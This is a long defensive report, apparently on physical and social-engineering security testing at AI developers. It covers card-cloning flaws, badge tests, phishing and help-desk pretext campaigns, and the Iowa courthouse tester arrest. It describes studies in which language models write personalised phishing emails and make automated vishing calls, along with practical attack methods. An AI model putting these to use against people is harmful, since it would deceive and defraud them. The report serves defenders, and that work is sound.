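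The researchers told dormakaba about the flaw in September 2022. The first hotels received the fix in November 2023, and by March 2024 about 36% of the locks had been updated or replaced. The work was slow because each hotel had to update or replace its locks, reissue every keycard and upgrade its front-desk software, and sometimes its lifts and car park. Neither the researchers nor dormakaba knew of any attacks, but the entry records might not have revealed one, because the flaw could make them attribute an entry to the wrong keycard or employee.

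Hotels that had upgraded often gave guests a different NXP card, the MIFARE Ultralight C. *BREAKMEIFYOUCAN!* (Nye, Teuwen and colleagues, January 2026) showed that in some real installations an attacker could cut the number of keys to try on this card from 2¹¹² to 2²⁸, about 268 million, which takes only modest computing power. The paper didn't show that the upgraded Saflok locks were affected. It recommends proper configuration and a different key for each card, among other remedies. Salto (2026), another lock maker, replied in February that the attack failed against its systems because they already used per-card keys and integrity checks on messages. This is Salto's claim about its own product, but its explanation is consistent with the paper's account of the weakness.

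### The wiring and the server

In many buildings, the cable between reader and controller carries the card's number unencrypted, even if the card protected it over the air. Evenchick and Baseggio (2015) showed in *Breaking Access Controls with BLEKey* that the signal on the wire looks the same for an old card and an encrypted one. The standard cable protocol, Wiegand, also sends data in only one direction. Ferraiolo and colleagues recommend considering faster two-way wiring, mainly for speed and because modern cards exchange more data. Two-way wiring also allows the reader and controller to encrypt their messages.

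The central software can also have security flaws. The security firm SEC Consult chose a dormakaba system called exos for its new Vienna office in 2017. *Hands-Free Lockpicking* describes how the firm's researchers examined the system when the firm moved out in 2023 and left it behind. SecurityWeek's *Access System Flaws Enabled Hackers to Unlock Doors at Major European Firms* reports that they found more than 20 flaws, including passwords and encryption keys built into the product, and that some of the flaws could have let hackers open doors remotely. Airports and energy firms use the system, and dormakaba said several thousand customers were affected, according to Paganini's *Dormakaba flaws allow to access major organizations’ doors* (2026).

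The fixes took almost two years. Werner Schober of SEC Consult, quoted in heise online's *Access control systems*, said such research is rare because independent testers almost never get realistic access to these systems. An AI developer could provide that access without putting any working door at risk by letting its red team attack a spare controller and a copy of the server.

### What a test with a copied badge can show

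A tester who opens a door with a copied badge has shown that the door accepts a card that people can copy. The client could learn most of this more cheaply by listing every reader, the card types it accepts and whose cryptographic key it uses. The tester can then use the copied badge to check that list, preferably at several doors, since a building often has readers from different years.

The tester can also find out whether anyone notices the duplicate. For example, a member of the control group could stay at a desk in San Francisco while the tester uses a copy of that person's badge at a data center in another state. The client records how long it takes for someone to call the badge's owner, if anyone does. Using a control group member's badge also keeps the names of uninvolved employees out of the logs of a staged break-in.

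At doors with a second check, the tester finds out whether the copied badge is enough to get in. A PIN pad may be switched off during working hours, or a guard may not look at the badge owner's photograph on the screen.

A failed attempt to copy a badge proves much less than a successful one. A tester who can't copy a modern badge in a week has shown that it would resist other people with a week, but the iCLASS SE researchers took seven years, and a foreign intelligence agency can take as long. The test also can't detect whether somebody has already copied a badge, because a good duplicate leaves the same log entries as the original.

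### Matching checks to areas

Ferraiolo and colleagues count how many of three things a person has proved: possession of the card, knowledge of a PIN, and a physical feature such as a fingerprint. They set the minimum number according to the area behind the door.

| Area | Who normally gets in | Minimum number of proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Anyone who belongs to the organisation | 1 |
| Limited | Members of a particular group or role | 2 |
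| Exclusion | Individually authorised people | 3 |

At an AI developer, the open-plan floor would probably count as Controlled, the server hall as Limited, and the cage holding the machines that store model weights as Exclusion. The guidelines are written for federal buildings, though others may adopt them. If a card is easy to copy, a door that requires both the card and a PIN is in effect protected only by the PIN.

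A person can present these proofs at different doors, such as a card at the outer door and a fingerprint at the inner one. Ferraiolo and colleagues allow this only if something ensures that the person at the inner door passed the outer check. That can be a gate or entry lock that admits one person at a time, or a system that opens the inner door only to someone who recently badged in at the outer one. The second method also stops some copied badges, because the system refuses a copy at the inner door if the badge wasn't recently used at the outer one.

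An alert on impossible movements can also detect copied badges across several sites. If a badge ID opens a door in San Francisco and another in Iowa twenty minutes later, one of the badges used is a copy. The alert works only if one system receives the records from both places. In a colocation data center, the owner may run the doors while the developer runs those at its own office. In that case, nobody compares the two logs unless the contract requires it.

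Ferraiolo and colleagues count a fingerprint check as one proof of identity at an unattended reader and as two when an attendant supervises it. They also note that some people don't have usable fingerprints and recommend a card with a PIN as the alternative. A tester should try the alternative, since an intruder can claim to need it.

OpenAI has reportedly adopted several of these defences. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had installed fingerprint access controls around its offices, added airlock-style entrances, and strengthened physical security at its data centers (Wilkins, *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*). The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). One of them linked the tighter security to the Chinese company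 DeepSeek, which OpenAI suspected of training on ChatGPT's output, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*.

If the report is right, a copied badge alone should no longer open those doors, although none of these accounts mentions a test. Fingerprint checks are less help against employees, whose prints are already in the system. Fingerprint locks would have kept the engineer accused of planting the recorder out of the executive conference room only if that door had one and his print wasn't authorized to open it.

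## Testing staff with phishing messages and pretext calls

An intruder who gets an employee to give up a login doesn't need a badge and can work from another country. Many office workers have been tested this way, because companies routinely send their own staff fake phishing emails. Researchers have much better data on these tests than on tests of physical entry. Three of the studies below each followed more than 14,000 employees for at least eight months.

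### How a campaign runs

The client first decides whom to target. A general campaign goes to all staff and shows how the organisation as a whole responds. A red team imitating a thief of model weights would target the few dozen people whose accounts can access the weights and the administrators who can reset those accounts. The tester then chooses a pretext that suits the targets' work, such as a shared document or a parking notice, and sends a message or makes a call.

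A client's email filters can distort the results of a phishing test even when testers have arranged for the messages to get through. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes two such problems in campaigns at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital group. In two months, a wrong setting made the filter quarantine nearly every test email sent to one group of employees. In some other campaigns, Microsoft's scanner opened the links to inspect them, and the researchers had to exclude those visits because they looked like employee clicks.

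The client and tester also have to agree on what counts as a failure. Clicking a link is the mildest failure. Typing a password into a fake page or approving a login that the employee didn't start is worse. Running a program from the message may be worst, because it can give an attacker control of a laptop that is already logged in. A tester can measure all of these with harmless stand-ins and has no reason to keep any password an employee types.

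The result of a phishing test depends heavily on whether it counts clicks or submitted logins. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns that a large American research university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Recipients clicked on 12.47% of the emails, but in the campaigns that asked for a login, they submitted one 2.99% of the time. Two testing firms could therefore report 12% and 3% for the same behaviour.

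Finally, the tester records who reported the message and how soon. Most people neither click nor report, so the click rate doesn't show how many people reported the message. At the university, staff reported 5.62% of the emails, and at least four in five emails produced neither a click nor a report. The tester also notes when the first report arrived and what the security team did with it, for example whether it deleted the same message from other inboxes.

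### Why a low click rate is weak comfort

Suppose an attacker writes to 50 people at an AI developer, and each has a 4% chance of falling for the message, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 resist is 0.96⁵⁰, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one falls for it is about 87%. This attacker would therefore usually get into a company where 96% of staff passed the test, provided that one login is enough. To bring the attacker's chance below 5%, the company would have to cut each person's chance of falling for the message to about 0.1%.

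The 4% is realistic. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment at a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. The company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. They clicked on 5.67% of the emails, and for 4.14% they went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a login or enabling a program hidden in a document. The company didn't check whether the logins were real, so a few people may have entered fake ones on purpose.

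That average combines groups with very different results. Two-thirds of the employees saw a warning above each test email saying that it looked suspicious, and one-third saw none. Employees without warnings performed 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 in the group that saw short warnings and 893 in the group that saw detailed ones. The rate was roughly 7.6% of emails without a warning and 2.4% of emails with one. No other measure in these studies reduced failures as much, but the warnings appeared only on the test emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test.

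At the hospital group, whether employees clicked depended most on which email they received. Ho and colleagues studied 19,789 employees, who received about one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. The share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8% for a notice about a suspended Outlook account to 30.8% for one about the vacation policy.

| Test email | Share of recipients who failed | Chance that at least one of 50 fails |
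|---|---|---|
| Outlook account reset, hospital group (click) | 1.8% | 60% |
| Average email with a warning, company (dangerous action) | 2.4% | 70% |
| Average email without a warning, company (dangerous action) | 7.6% | 98% |
| Vacation policy, hospital group (click) | 30.8% | Over 99.9% |

The last column assumes that the 50 people act independently. If one target warns the rest, the true chance is lower, but even the weakest email in the hospital study would probably have caught somebody. The range also shows how easily a client can overestimate its progress. If a company sends a vacation notice in spring and an account reset in autumn, its click rate will fall sharply even if nobody has learned anything.

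People who pass one test often fail a later one. In the first month 9.7% of the hospital staff clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. At the company that Lain and colleagues studied, 25% of employees performed a dangerous action at least once. If all employees within each warning group had been equally gullible, a little under 30% would have done so by chance, so the failures did not come mainly from a small careless minority that the company could have identified and retrained. Repeat clicking was more evident at the university, where staff who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not.

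### How little training changes

Companies usually send anyone who fails a test straight to a web page explaining what they missed. Lain and colleagues randomly assigned half of their participants to see this page if they failed. That half performed 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the other half. The page may have given people a false sense of security, since 43% of the questionnaire respondents who remembered seeing it said it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so the evidence for this explanation is weak, but the main result is based on thousands of people.

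Ho and colleagues randomly divided the hospital staff into a group that saw only an error page after clicking and four groups that saw different kinds of training. The trained groups' average failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower. After adjusting for which emails people got, the researchers estimated a relative reduction of 9.5%. A reduction of that size would lower the attacker's chance with the 50 targets above from 87% to about 84%. The hospital group's compulsory annual security course did no better, since employees who had just taken it failed as often as those who had taken it a year earlier.

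One reason is that few people read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail later tests, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Employees who completed static pages were more likely to fail with each additional page, perhaps because only people who keep clicking phishing links see several.

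Hydari and colleagues tried to separate the effect of clicking and then being trained from stable differences between employees. They concluded that those differences explain most repeat clicking, but that an earlier click, together with the training page that followed it, raises the chance of another by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Pages that told people how to report a message, or explained the emotions and mental shortcuts it exploited, largely removed this effect, while pages that marked the email's suspicious features slightly increased it.

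A warning helped much more in the Twente key experiment, but those employees got it before the test, and the benefit may not have lasted. Training after a failed phishing test reaches only the people who failed it, typically about a tenth of the hospital staff in each test.

### What limits the damage

Somebody will probably fall for a convincing phishing message, so the most important defences are those that still work afterwards. Ho and colleagues suggest that an organisation with limited money would get more from technical measures than from training. Their examples are logins that use a physical key and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct site.

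A physical security key creates a separate secret for each website it is registered with. At login, the browser sends the key the address of the page the employee is on. On a fake page the address doesn't match, so the key can't produce a valid login, however convincing the page looks. A six-digit code from a phone lacks this protection, because an employee can type it into the fake page and the attacker can then type it into the real one.

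A company can also use device checks, which let only laptops it manages connect to its systems, so a stolen password is useless on the thief's own machine. Neither measure helps when an employee runs harmful software on an approved laptop. Preventing that requires laptops that block unapproved programs. Anthropic lists all three measures among its protections for model weights, along with a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary. Anthropic blacked out its caveats on six of the ten protections, so outsiders can't tell which ones have exceptions.

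A two-person rule helps less than one might expect if any two people can satisfy it. With 50 targets and a 4% chance that each falls for the message, the chance that at least two do is 60%. The attacker then has to use both accounts before anybody notices, and how soon somebody notices depends on staff reporting.

Lain and colleagues found that staff report quickly. About 10% of reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30 to 40% within half an hour. Employees who used computers for varied office work reported 22% of the test emails. At these rates, 50 targets would produce about 11 reports, one in the first five minutes and three or four in the first half hour. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15-month study, and those who were told they had caught a malicious email reported more. In the last five months, their reports also exposed 252 real phishing campaigns that had got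 past the company's filters. Software sorted most of the reports, leaving the IT department to check about 1.5 emails a day by hand.

The researchers doubted that their results would apply to companies of highly specialised IT workers, and a frontier developer comes close to that description. Its engineers may report more suspicious messages than logistics staff do, or they may delete them without telling anyone.

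A client can test most of these defences without deceiving anyone. A volunteer types a real password into the tester's fake page, and the tester tries to log in with it. If the login fails, the client learns that a stolen password alone is not enough to get in, which click rates don't measure. If the login works, the client can see which systems the tester reaches and how long the security team takes to notice.

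### Calls to employees and the help desk

In a pretext call, the caller can adjust to each answer, and the employee has no link to inspect and little time to think. The Twente phone experiment measured how often such calls work on people who have had no warning. The tester notes whether the employee gave out information, followed an instruction or ended the call, and whether they reported the call to security. Laws on call recording and impersonation limit how the tester may conduct these calls.

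The help desk deserves its own test because its staff can undo the defences that protect everyone else. A physical security key can't be phished, but employees lose their keys, and somebody must be able to register new ones. If the help desk does that for any caller who sounds stressed and knows an employee number, an attacker can phone the help desk instead of sending emails. The tester poses as a locked-out employee, preferably a member of the control group who has agreed to it, and asks for a reset. A good procedure requires a check that the caller can't pass just by talking, such as a call back to the number on file, a manager's confirmation or a visit in person.

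Help-desk workers are judged on how fast they solve problems, so when one fails a test, the fault may lie in the targets set by management. The test report is most useful when it identifies the step that the procedure lacked or allowed the worker to skip.

### AI-written messages and AI voices

Attackers used to have to choose between sending one crude message to thousands of people and spending hours researching a single target, but language models have mostly removed the need to choose. In a field experiment described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) searched the web for 7,700 people's email addresses and had a model write messages using what they found about each person. *AI Goes Phishing*, published by BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, says that personalised phishing raised click rates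 by a factor of 2.4, though its headline claims that the AI-generated emails were three times as effective as generic ones. It adds that the emails cost next to nothing. Even the lower figure would raise a 4% chance of deceiving each target to nearly 10%, and an attacker with 50 targets would then almost certainly deceive at least one.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied which details make phishing emails more effective. They recruited 180 working Americans, who supplied facts about their jobs, and had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, write eight phishing emails to each. The emails used four levels of information, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. The odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose by 28% with each level, roughly doubling from the lowest to the highest. Participants became suspicious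 when details were wrong or vague, or when a request came through an unusual channel.

Participants knew the emails were fake, so the study shows what people find convincing but can't predict how often they would click at work. As the emails became more personal, fewer of the people who chose not to click said they would report the message, and more said they would delete it. If employees behave the same way, security teams will get fewer of the early reports that Lain and colleagues counted on in a targeted attack than in a mass mailing.

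Public posts can supply the personal details for phishing emails. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested AI-written emails that drew on public social media data. Participants had a moderate knowledge of phishing but still rated the emails as realistic. The more personal an email was and the more credible its sender seemed, the less suspicious participants found it.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment, first circulated in 2024, that compared AI with human experts by sending emails to 101 people in four groups. In the control group 12% clicked, as did 54% of those sent emails by human experts, 54% of those sent emails written entirely by AI, and 56% of those sent emails written by AI with a human's help. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be chance, but with about 25 people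 in each group, the experiment could have missed a 20-point difference between the experts and the AI in either direction. The AI's research on its targets was accurate in 88% of cases. A tester can now prepare 50 separate pretexts for little more than the cost of one.

AI can also make the phone calls. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), researchers asked volunteers to play employees who handle a company's outside calls, and gave them a mixture of public and sensitive information. AI callers rang each volunteer three times, with a different personality and goal each time. The volunteers weren't told that the callers were machines or what the calls were for, and each new group got more warnings than the one before. An AI developer could copy this design for its help desk, since the staff would know they were in an exercise but not which calls to distrust.

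*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) played people the opening of scam calls, some with human voices and some with AI voices. Spotting a synthetic voice is useful, but a help desk that relies on it can still be fooled by a human impostor. Calling back the number on file stops both kinds of impostor.

### Fake recruiters and false job applicants

AI researchers often hear from genuine recruiters, so a message from a fake one is unlikely to seem odd. The fake recruiter may send a job description that contains malware, or hold a friendly interview and ask about unpublished work. The conversation usually takes place on a personal account or phone, which the company's filters don't cover and the company has no obvious right to test. Testers can stay within bounds by contacting staff only at their work addresses, and can count how many people open the attachment on a company laptop or mention confidential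 projects in a call.

A fake job offer used as a test also reveals which employees are interested in leaving, so the testing firm should give the client totals without names. Employees who find out that their employer was behind the offer may start looking for another job.

An attacker can also get inside by applying for a job. RAND's list of attacks on AI developers includes getting one's own candidate hired, and the engineer charged over the recorder at OpenAI was an employee, although no court has found that he took the job for that purpose. To test hiring, a tester applies under an invented identity, and the client records which stage stops the application: the identity check, the references, the interview or the delivery of the laptop. A few people in the personnel department have to know about the test so that the tester doesn't take a place from a genuine candidate, and it should end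 before the tester gets access to anything real.

Contractors may be the easier route, because another company vets them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a footnote in Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026 acknowledges that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got hired at one of the company's vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. About 50,000 people worked for these vendors, which supply human feedback on the models. Anthropic judged the screening at many of them too weak to stop even the less capable would-be weapon makers it worries about.

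The risk came from what contractors could ask a model, and did not extend to the weights. From May 2025 to April 2026, neither the filters that block help with biological weapons nor the logging that would have flagged the contractors' conversations was running on them. Anthropic later had a model search the roughly 133 million exchanges. Its staff read the 62 flagged conversations that didn't come from its own teams or from deliberate red-teaming, and found no clear misuse. Anthropic took the gap as a sign that there were probably others it didn't know about.

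Contractors did misuse their access in a separate case. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few people at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, their access included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic blocked this method of access within a day and said nobody had reached model weights or customer data.

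Anthropic's statement about hiring is a judgement about its vendors' screening, and the published accounts don't mention anyone testing that screening with a false applicant. Such a test would have been cheap. The vendor has to consent because it does the hiring, but a developer can write that consent into the contract and ask for a test of the vendor's help desk at the same time.

### The case against deceiving employees

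A company that tests staff with phishing messages or pretext calls deceives them, usually without asking first. Dimkov warns that physical tests can distress employees and damage their trust in the organisation, and this applies to emails too. Ho and colleagues summarise studies that found more stress, less confidence in one's ability to cope, and fatigue from constant warnings. They also cite interviews in which employees viewed the exercises favourably, as a chance to learn and stay alert. Those interviews were voluntary, so the angriest employees may not have taken part.

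The worst disputes over phishing tests have been about the pretexts used. In December 2020 the web-hosting company GoDaddy sent staff an email promising a $650 holiday bonus, then told those who had responded that they had failed a phishing test. It apologised after the story became public. In August 2024 the University of California, Santa Cruz, apologised for a test email that announced a case of Ebola on campus. A false health alert can distress people, and it may also lead them to ignore a real one.

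Those who run such tests reply that criminals use these same stories and that a polite test measures the wrong thing. Lain and colleagues argue that the risk to participants was minimal because employees get real phishing emails anyway, though they accept that tests can waste people's time and make them distrust the company. In their own study, a fake message from the chief executive caused so much confusion that the company cancelled it.

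The hospital figures weaken the argument for cruel pretexts. An email about the dress code fooled 28% of recipients, one about a traffic ticket 19%, and a notice about changes to building evacuation 10%. Testers can evidently make a test hard with routine office topics, without promising money to people who need it or frightening them about their health.

Phishing tests can also work when employees have general notice of them. Employees at both the company and the hospital group knew that their employer sometimes sent fake phishing emails, but not when, and many still clicked. Neither employer told them afterwards which emails had been tests, except through the training pages. An AI developer could easily do better by explaining each campaign to all staff once it ends, including what the security team got wrong.

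Punishing employees who fail these tests is harder to defend. UC San Diego Health assured its staff that their results would not affect their jobs, and the company that worked with Lain and colleagues promised the researchers not to use the data to assess performance. Such promises make practical as well as moral sense. Among employees who fell for a test email and saw no training page, 6% realised their mistake and reported the message immediately. In a real attack, the security team can lock an account if its owner reports having just typed in the password, but people who expect to be punished have a good reason to keep quiet.

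## The 2019 arrest of two testers at an Iowa courthouse

A badly arranged test can also harm the testers. Shortly after 1 a.m. on 11 September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Dallas County, Iowa, handcuffed Gary DeMercurio, who now goes by Gabby, and Justin Wynn, two penetration testers who had broken into the county courthouse. The state's court system had hired their employer, the Colorado security company Coalfire, to test the building, and the two were carrying a signed letter of authorization. The county attorney took more than four months to drop the charges, and in 2026 the county agreed to pay them $600,000.

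Most of the detail about the arrest comes from *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, which DeMercurio and Wynn, the two testers, filed in the lawsuit that followed. It sets out the night minute by minute from police body cameras and sworn testimony. Their lawyer wrote it to stop a judge from deciding the case for the county without a trial, so he chose the facts that helped them, and the case settled before a jury could weigh those facts. The times and the words caught on video are more reliable than the document's remarks about the sheriff's motives.

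### What the contract allowed

The Iowa Judicial Branch had hired Coalfire once before, in 2015, for a security test that included physical entry. That test used the same kind of letter and went without trouble. In 2019 they drew up new rules of engagement for 8 to 13 September. The rules listed five sites: the Judicial Branch Building, the Polk County Courthouse, the Juvenile Justice Center and the Criminal Court Area, all in Des Moines, and the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. According to the filing, the testers could attempt physical entry at three of the five, including Adel. The testers later said they could attempt it at all five.

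The testers could pose as staff or contractors, tailgate employees and enter restricted areas, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020). They could not subvert alarms, force doors open or go anywhere that required protective equipment. The Darknet Diaries podcast episode *The Courthouse* (2026), which includes interviews with both testers, adds that the rules of engagement allowed lockpicks. Allowing lockpicks but banning forced doors left it unclear whether the testers could use a tool that slides a latch back without damaging the door. The testers took the ban to mean physical damage, such as breaking a window, while the sheriff took it to cover any tool that opened a locked door.

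The wording on hours was even less clear. One clause set testing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Mountain time, although Iowa is on Central time, and another allowed physical testing "during the day and evening". At one point in their filing, DeMercurio and Wynn give the window as 6 p.m. to 6 a.m., the reverse of the first clause. They entered the Adel courthouse at about half past midnight, or 11:30 p.m. Mountain time. That was outside the hours in the first clause, and readers could disagree about whether it was "evening". In its answer to the lawsuit, the county admitted that the testers had gone there on the "evening" of 10 to 11 September.

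Wynn told Darknet Diaries that the client had asked them by phone to focus on after-hours testing, but nobody wrote this into the 28-page document. DeMercurio said that writing out everything from such calls would make a contract a hundred pages long, though one sentence would have been enough to record this request.

Some evidence supports Wynn's account. On their first night, the testers left a business card on an official's desk in the Judicial Branch Building, and the official emailed his congratulations on the morning of 10 September. At least one of their clients therefore knew that they were working at night and did not object, though the state owned that building but not the courthouse in Adel.

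Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the Judicial Branch had asked the company not to tell local police or security staff about the tests, and that state officials had not told them either. For protection, the testers had the letter, which carried the signatures and phone numbers of three Judicial Branch employees: the information security officer, the chief information officer and the infrastructure manager.

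### The alarm and the phone check

The letter had apparently worked earlier that week. DeMercurio and Wynn (2026) recalled in *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* that a state trooper had found them in the Judicial Branch Building, checked their authorization and let them continue. The Associated Press (2019) had reported that they entered that building and the Polk County Courthouse undetected. The testers told Darknet Diaries that they had set off an alarm at another courthouse by propping a door open, and that nobody came.

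In Adel they found the front door unlatched. It opened without setting off the alarm, and they guessed that someone had armed the system without shutting the door properly. They closed the door, let it lock, and opened it again by working the latch with a piece of plastic cutting board. This time the alarm sounded.

Accounts differ on whether the testers meant to set off the alarm. In the court filing, DeMercurio and Wynn state that they "intentionally tripped the alarm". David Kennedy, who runs a rival testing firm, had written the same in *A Message of Support* (October 2019), explaining that they wanted to time the police response. In the 2026 statement, the alarm "finally triggered", which sounds more like luck. On the podcast, the testers said they had seen the panel armed, expected the alarm to go off and hoped it would. These versions are compatible if they opened a door knowing the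 alarm would probably go off. Whether they set it off deliberately matters for judging the test, because a police alarm sends real officers out at speed.

Sheriff Chad Leonard made a different accusation, that the pair had tried to turn off the alarm, which would have broken the contract. Coalfire vehemently denied it. According to the filing, when lawyers questioned Leonard under oath, the only evidence he could cite was an admission he said the testers had made in their own testimony. DeMercurio denied the accusation in his testimony.

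The testers went up to the third floor to see who would come. An Adel police officer arrived at 12:31, followed by sheriff's deputies, who had trouble getting in because their access cards did not work. At about 12:41 the testers came downstairs with their hands raised, handed over their driving licences and the letter, and explained the job. Wynn offered to show the deputies the rules of engagement on his laptop, but nobody accepted. The body cameras recorded a friendly conversation, and one deputy asked how to get a job like that.

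Meanwhile, a sergeant named Vanderleest called the contacts. The testers say the first number went unanswered, the second was disconnected, and the third reached Andrew Shirley of the Judicial Branch. According to their filing, Shirley confirmed they were acting within the contract. Shirley was more cautious in his written statement, saying he told the officer about the letter and "said I thought it covered the situation". In an Ars Technica account quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, one contact did not answer and another doubted that the testers had permission for physical entry.

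The video supports the testers here, at least on what the sergeant understood. At 12:53 he told his colleagues that he had spoken to the courts' security chief and that the pair were working under a contract. When a deputy asked, "are they good to go?", Vanderleest said they were. The testers might have been back at their car a minute later, but they stayed to answer questions.

### The sheriff's objection

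Leonard arrived at 12:56, though nobody at the scene had asked for him. He had already told Vanderleest by phone that the building belonged to the county, not the courts. He told the testers, "You realize this isn't the Court's property, it's the County's property". DeMercurio replied that the client had given them this address. Within a minute Leonard was asking the Adel officer to take them in. The officer was heard wondering why he should if this was county property, and he soon drove away. The deputies arrested the testers at 1:04, about half an hour after the first patrol car arrived.

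One deputy switched off his body camera as the sheriff pulled up, a breach of department policy, according to the filing. Others kept recording, and their footage conflicts with some of Leonard's later explanations. He testified that he believed he had looked at the letter before ordering the arrest. According to CyberScoop, he also told Wired that DeMercurio had handed it to him dismissively. The testers' lawyer wrote that the video shows no letter in Leonard's hands at that point. Leonard conceded that he had not spoken to any state employee before giving the order.

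Sheriff Leonard had an arguable point about the building. The county owns the courthouse and his office guards it, and he compared himself to a homeowner whose house had been broken into. The courts were only tenants, and it isn't obvious that a tenant can give permission on the owner's behalf. The testers answered in their filing that security there was a shared job. A committee chaired by a judge handled it, a judge's 2008 order set rules that the sheriff had to carry out, and Leonard admitted that the judiciary was a "rent-free tenant". This shows that the courts had a say in protecting the building, but it doesn't settle whether they could let strangers into all of it at midnight.

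Even if Leonard was right about who owned the courthouse, that alone did not make the entry burglary. The testers' lawyer argued that burglary requires an intent to commit a crime inside, and the testers' conduct suggested they had none, since they handed over a signed letter and waited for the police. By November Leonard was telling Ars Technica that he didn't want the testers to have this on their records if they really had been meant to be there, though he still denied that the state could authorise the entry.

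At a public meeting that security professionals held in Adel that month, the sheriff defended the arrests. He said five deputies had driven to the courthouse at 140 miles an hour, and if one of them had killed somebody on the way, the family would have learned that it was all for a test. He also said that strangers from Florida and Seattle were unlikely to come back for questioning once he let them go, and that he would have helped if anyone had told him about the test beforehand. The testers' lawyer found no dashboard video of anyone going above 100, though driving at close to that speed would still have endangered other people on the road.

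### Jail, charges and a settlement

The testers spent about 20 hours in jail by their own count, or nearly 24 according to press reports. Bond was first set at $5,000 each. Leonard called Shirley at 1:46 a.m., and Shirley called him at 3:38. Both times Shirley insisted that the testers were doing their job, but Leonard testified that he did not believe Shirley because Shirley would not come to the jail. Shirley denied that anyone had asked him to. By about 8 a.m., a court administrator whom Leonard trusted had confirmed that the people named in the letter were state employees.

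An hour later the testers, in shackles, went before a magistrate in the courthouse they had broken into. DeMercurio recalled her answering that she worked for the state herself and would have known about any such test. The county attorney, Charles Sinnard, asked for bond, and she set it at $50,000 each. Leonard, who was in the room, says he and Sinnard told her the testers might be telling the truth. Sinnard testified that he had never said so and had heard nothing new from Leonard since about three that morning.

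The magistrate later swore that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known the facts. In their 2026 statement, DeMercurio and Wynn put this as "likely would have released us", which is stronger than her sworn account. None of the three people who had signed the letter came to the hearing, although DeMercurio says one of them had promised by phone to be there first thing in the morning.

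The police accused them of third-degree burglary, a felony that carries up to five years in prison, and possession of burglary tools. In late October Sinnard reduced the charges to trespass, a misdemeanour. While the charges were pending, the pair could not work for clients who ran background checks on testers. They refused to plead guilty, and on 30 January 2020 Sinnard dropped the case in a joint statement with Coalfire that called for clearer communication. Leonard still insisted that the testers had acted illegally, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). McAndrew said he knew of no legal way to remove the arrests from the federal database.

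The testers then sued, but the state was immune, which left the county and the sheriff's office as defendants. According to the testers, the county's early offers were about $50,000. On 21 January 2026, shortly before the trial date, the two sides settled for $600,000 with no confidentiality requirement, according to a press release by the testers' lawyer, The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (2026). The lawyer called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch. By the time of the settlement, Leonard had retired and moved to another state. DeMercurio says the county's insurance covered the sheriff's office, so Leonard paid nothing himself.

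The settlement did not establish that the testers' work was authorised, although DeMercurio and Wynn wrote that it did. No judge ruled on the question, and parties settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial. Wynn also calls the result a precedent for other testers. It does not bind any court, but other sheriffs may consider the amount paid before making a similar arrest.

### What the investigators and senators found wrong

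The Iowa Judicial Branch first said that it had hired Coalfire to test electronic access to court records, not to force "entry into a building". It then released a contract that named physical targets, as Hanson (2019) reported in *Courthouse break-ins appear part of Iowa security contract*. Coalfire conceded in a statement the same day that the two sides had read the agreement differently. The Iowa Supreme Court hired the law firm Faegre Baker Daniels to investigate, and two former federal prosecutors led the work.

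The investigators' report came out in October 2019. They found no deception or ill intent by Coalfire or the court administrators, but they found ambiguous contract language and poor management and oversight. They thought the greatest problem was that nobody had considered the effect on the counties, which guard their own courthouses. KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins* adds that no lawyer for the courts had reviewed the agreement, and that the investigators questioned the wisdom of a midnight break-in on the anniversary of the September 11 attacks.

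The report is the closest thing to a neutral account. The Judicial Branch paid for it, but it still includes considerable criticism of the branch. It lacks the police side of the story because the county attorneys gave the investigators no information.

On the central legal question, the investigators thought the state courts could probably manage security in the areas they oversee inside a county courthouse, but found it unclear whether that authority went beyond the courtrooms, jury rooms and judges' chambers. The testers, however, said on Darknet Diaries that the investigation had found the state entitled, as a tenant, to authorise the test. The Associated Press and KGLO both reported the investigators' doubt, so the testers' account seems too favourable to their side.

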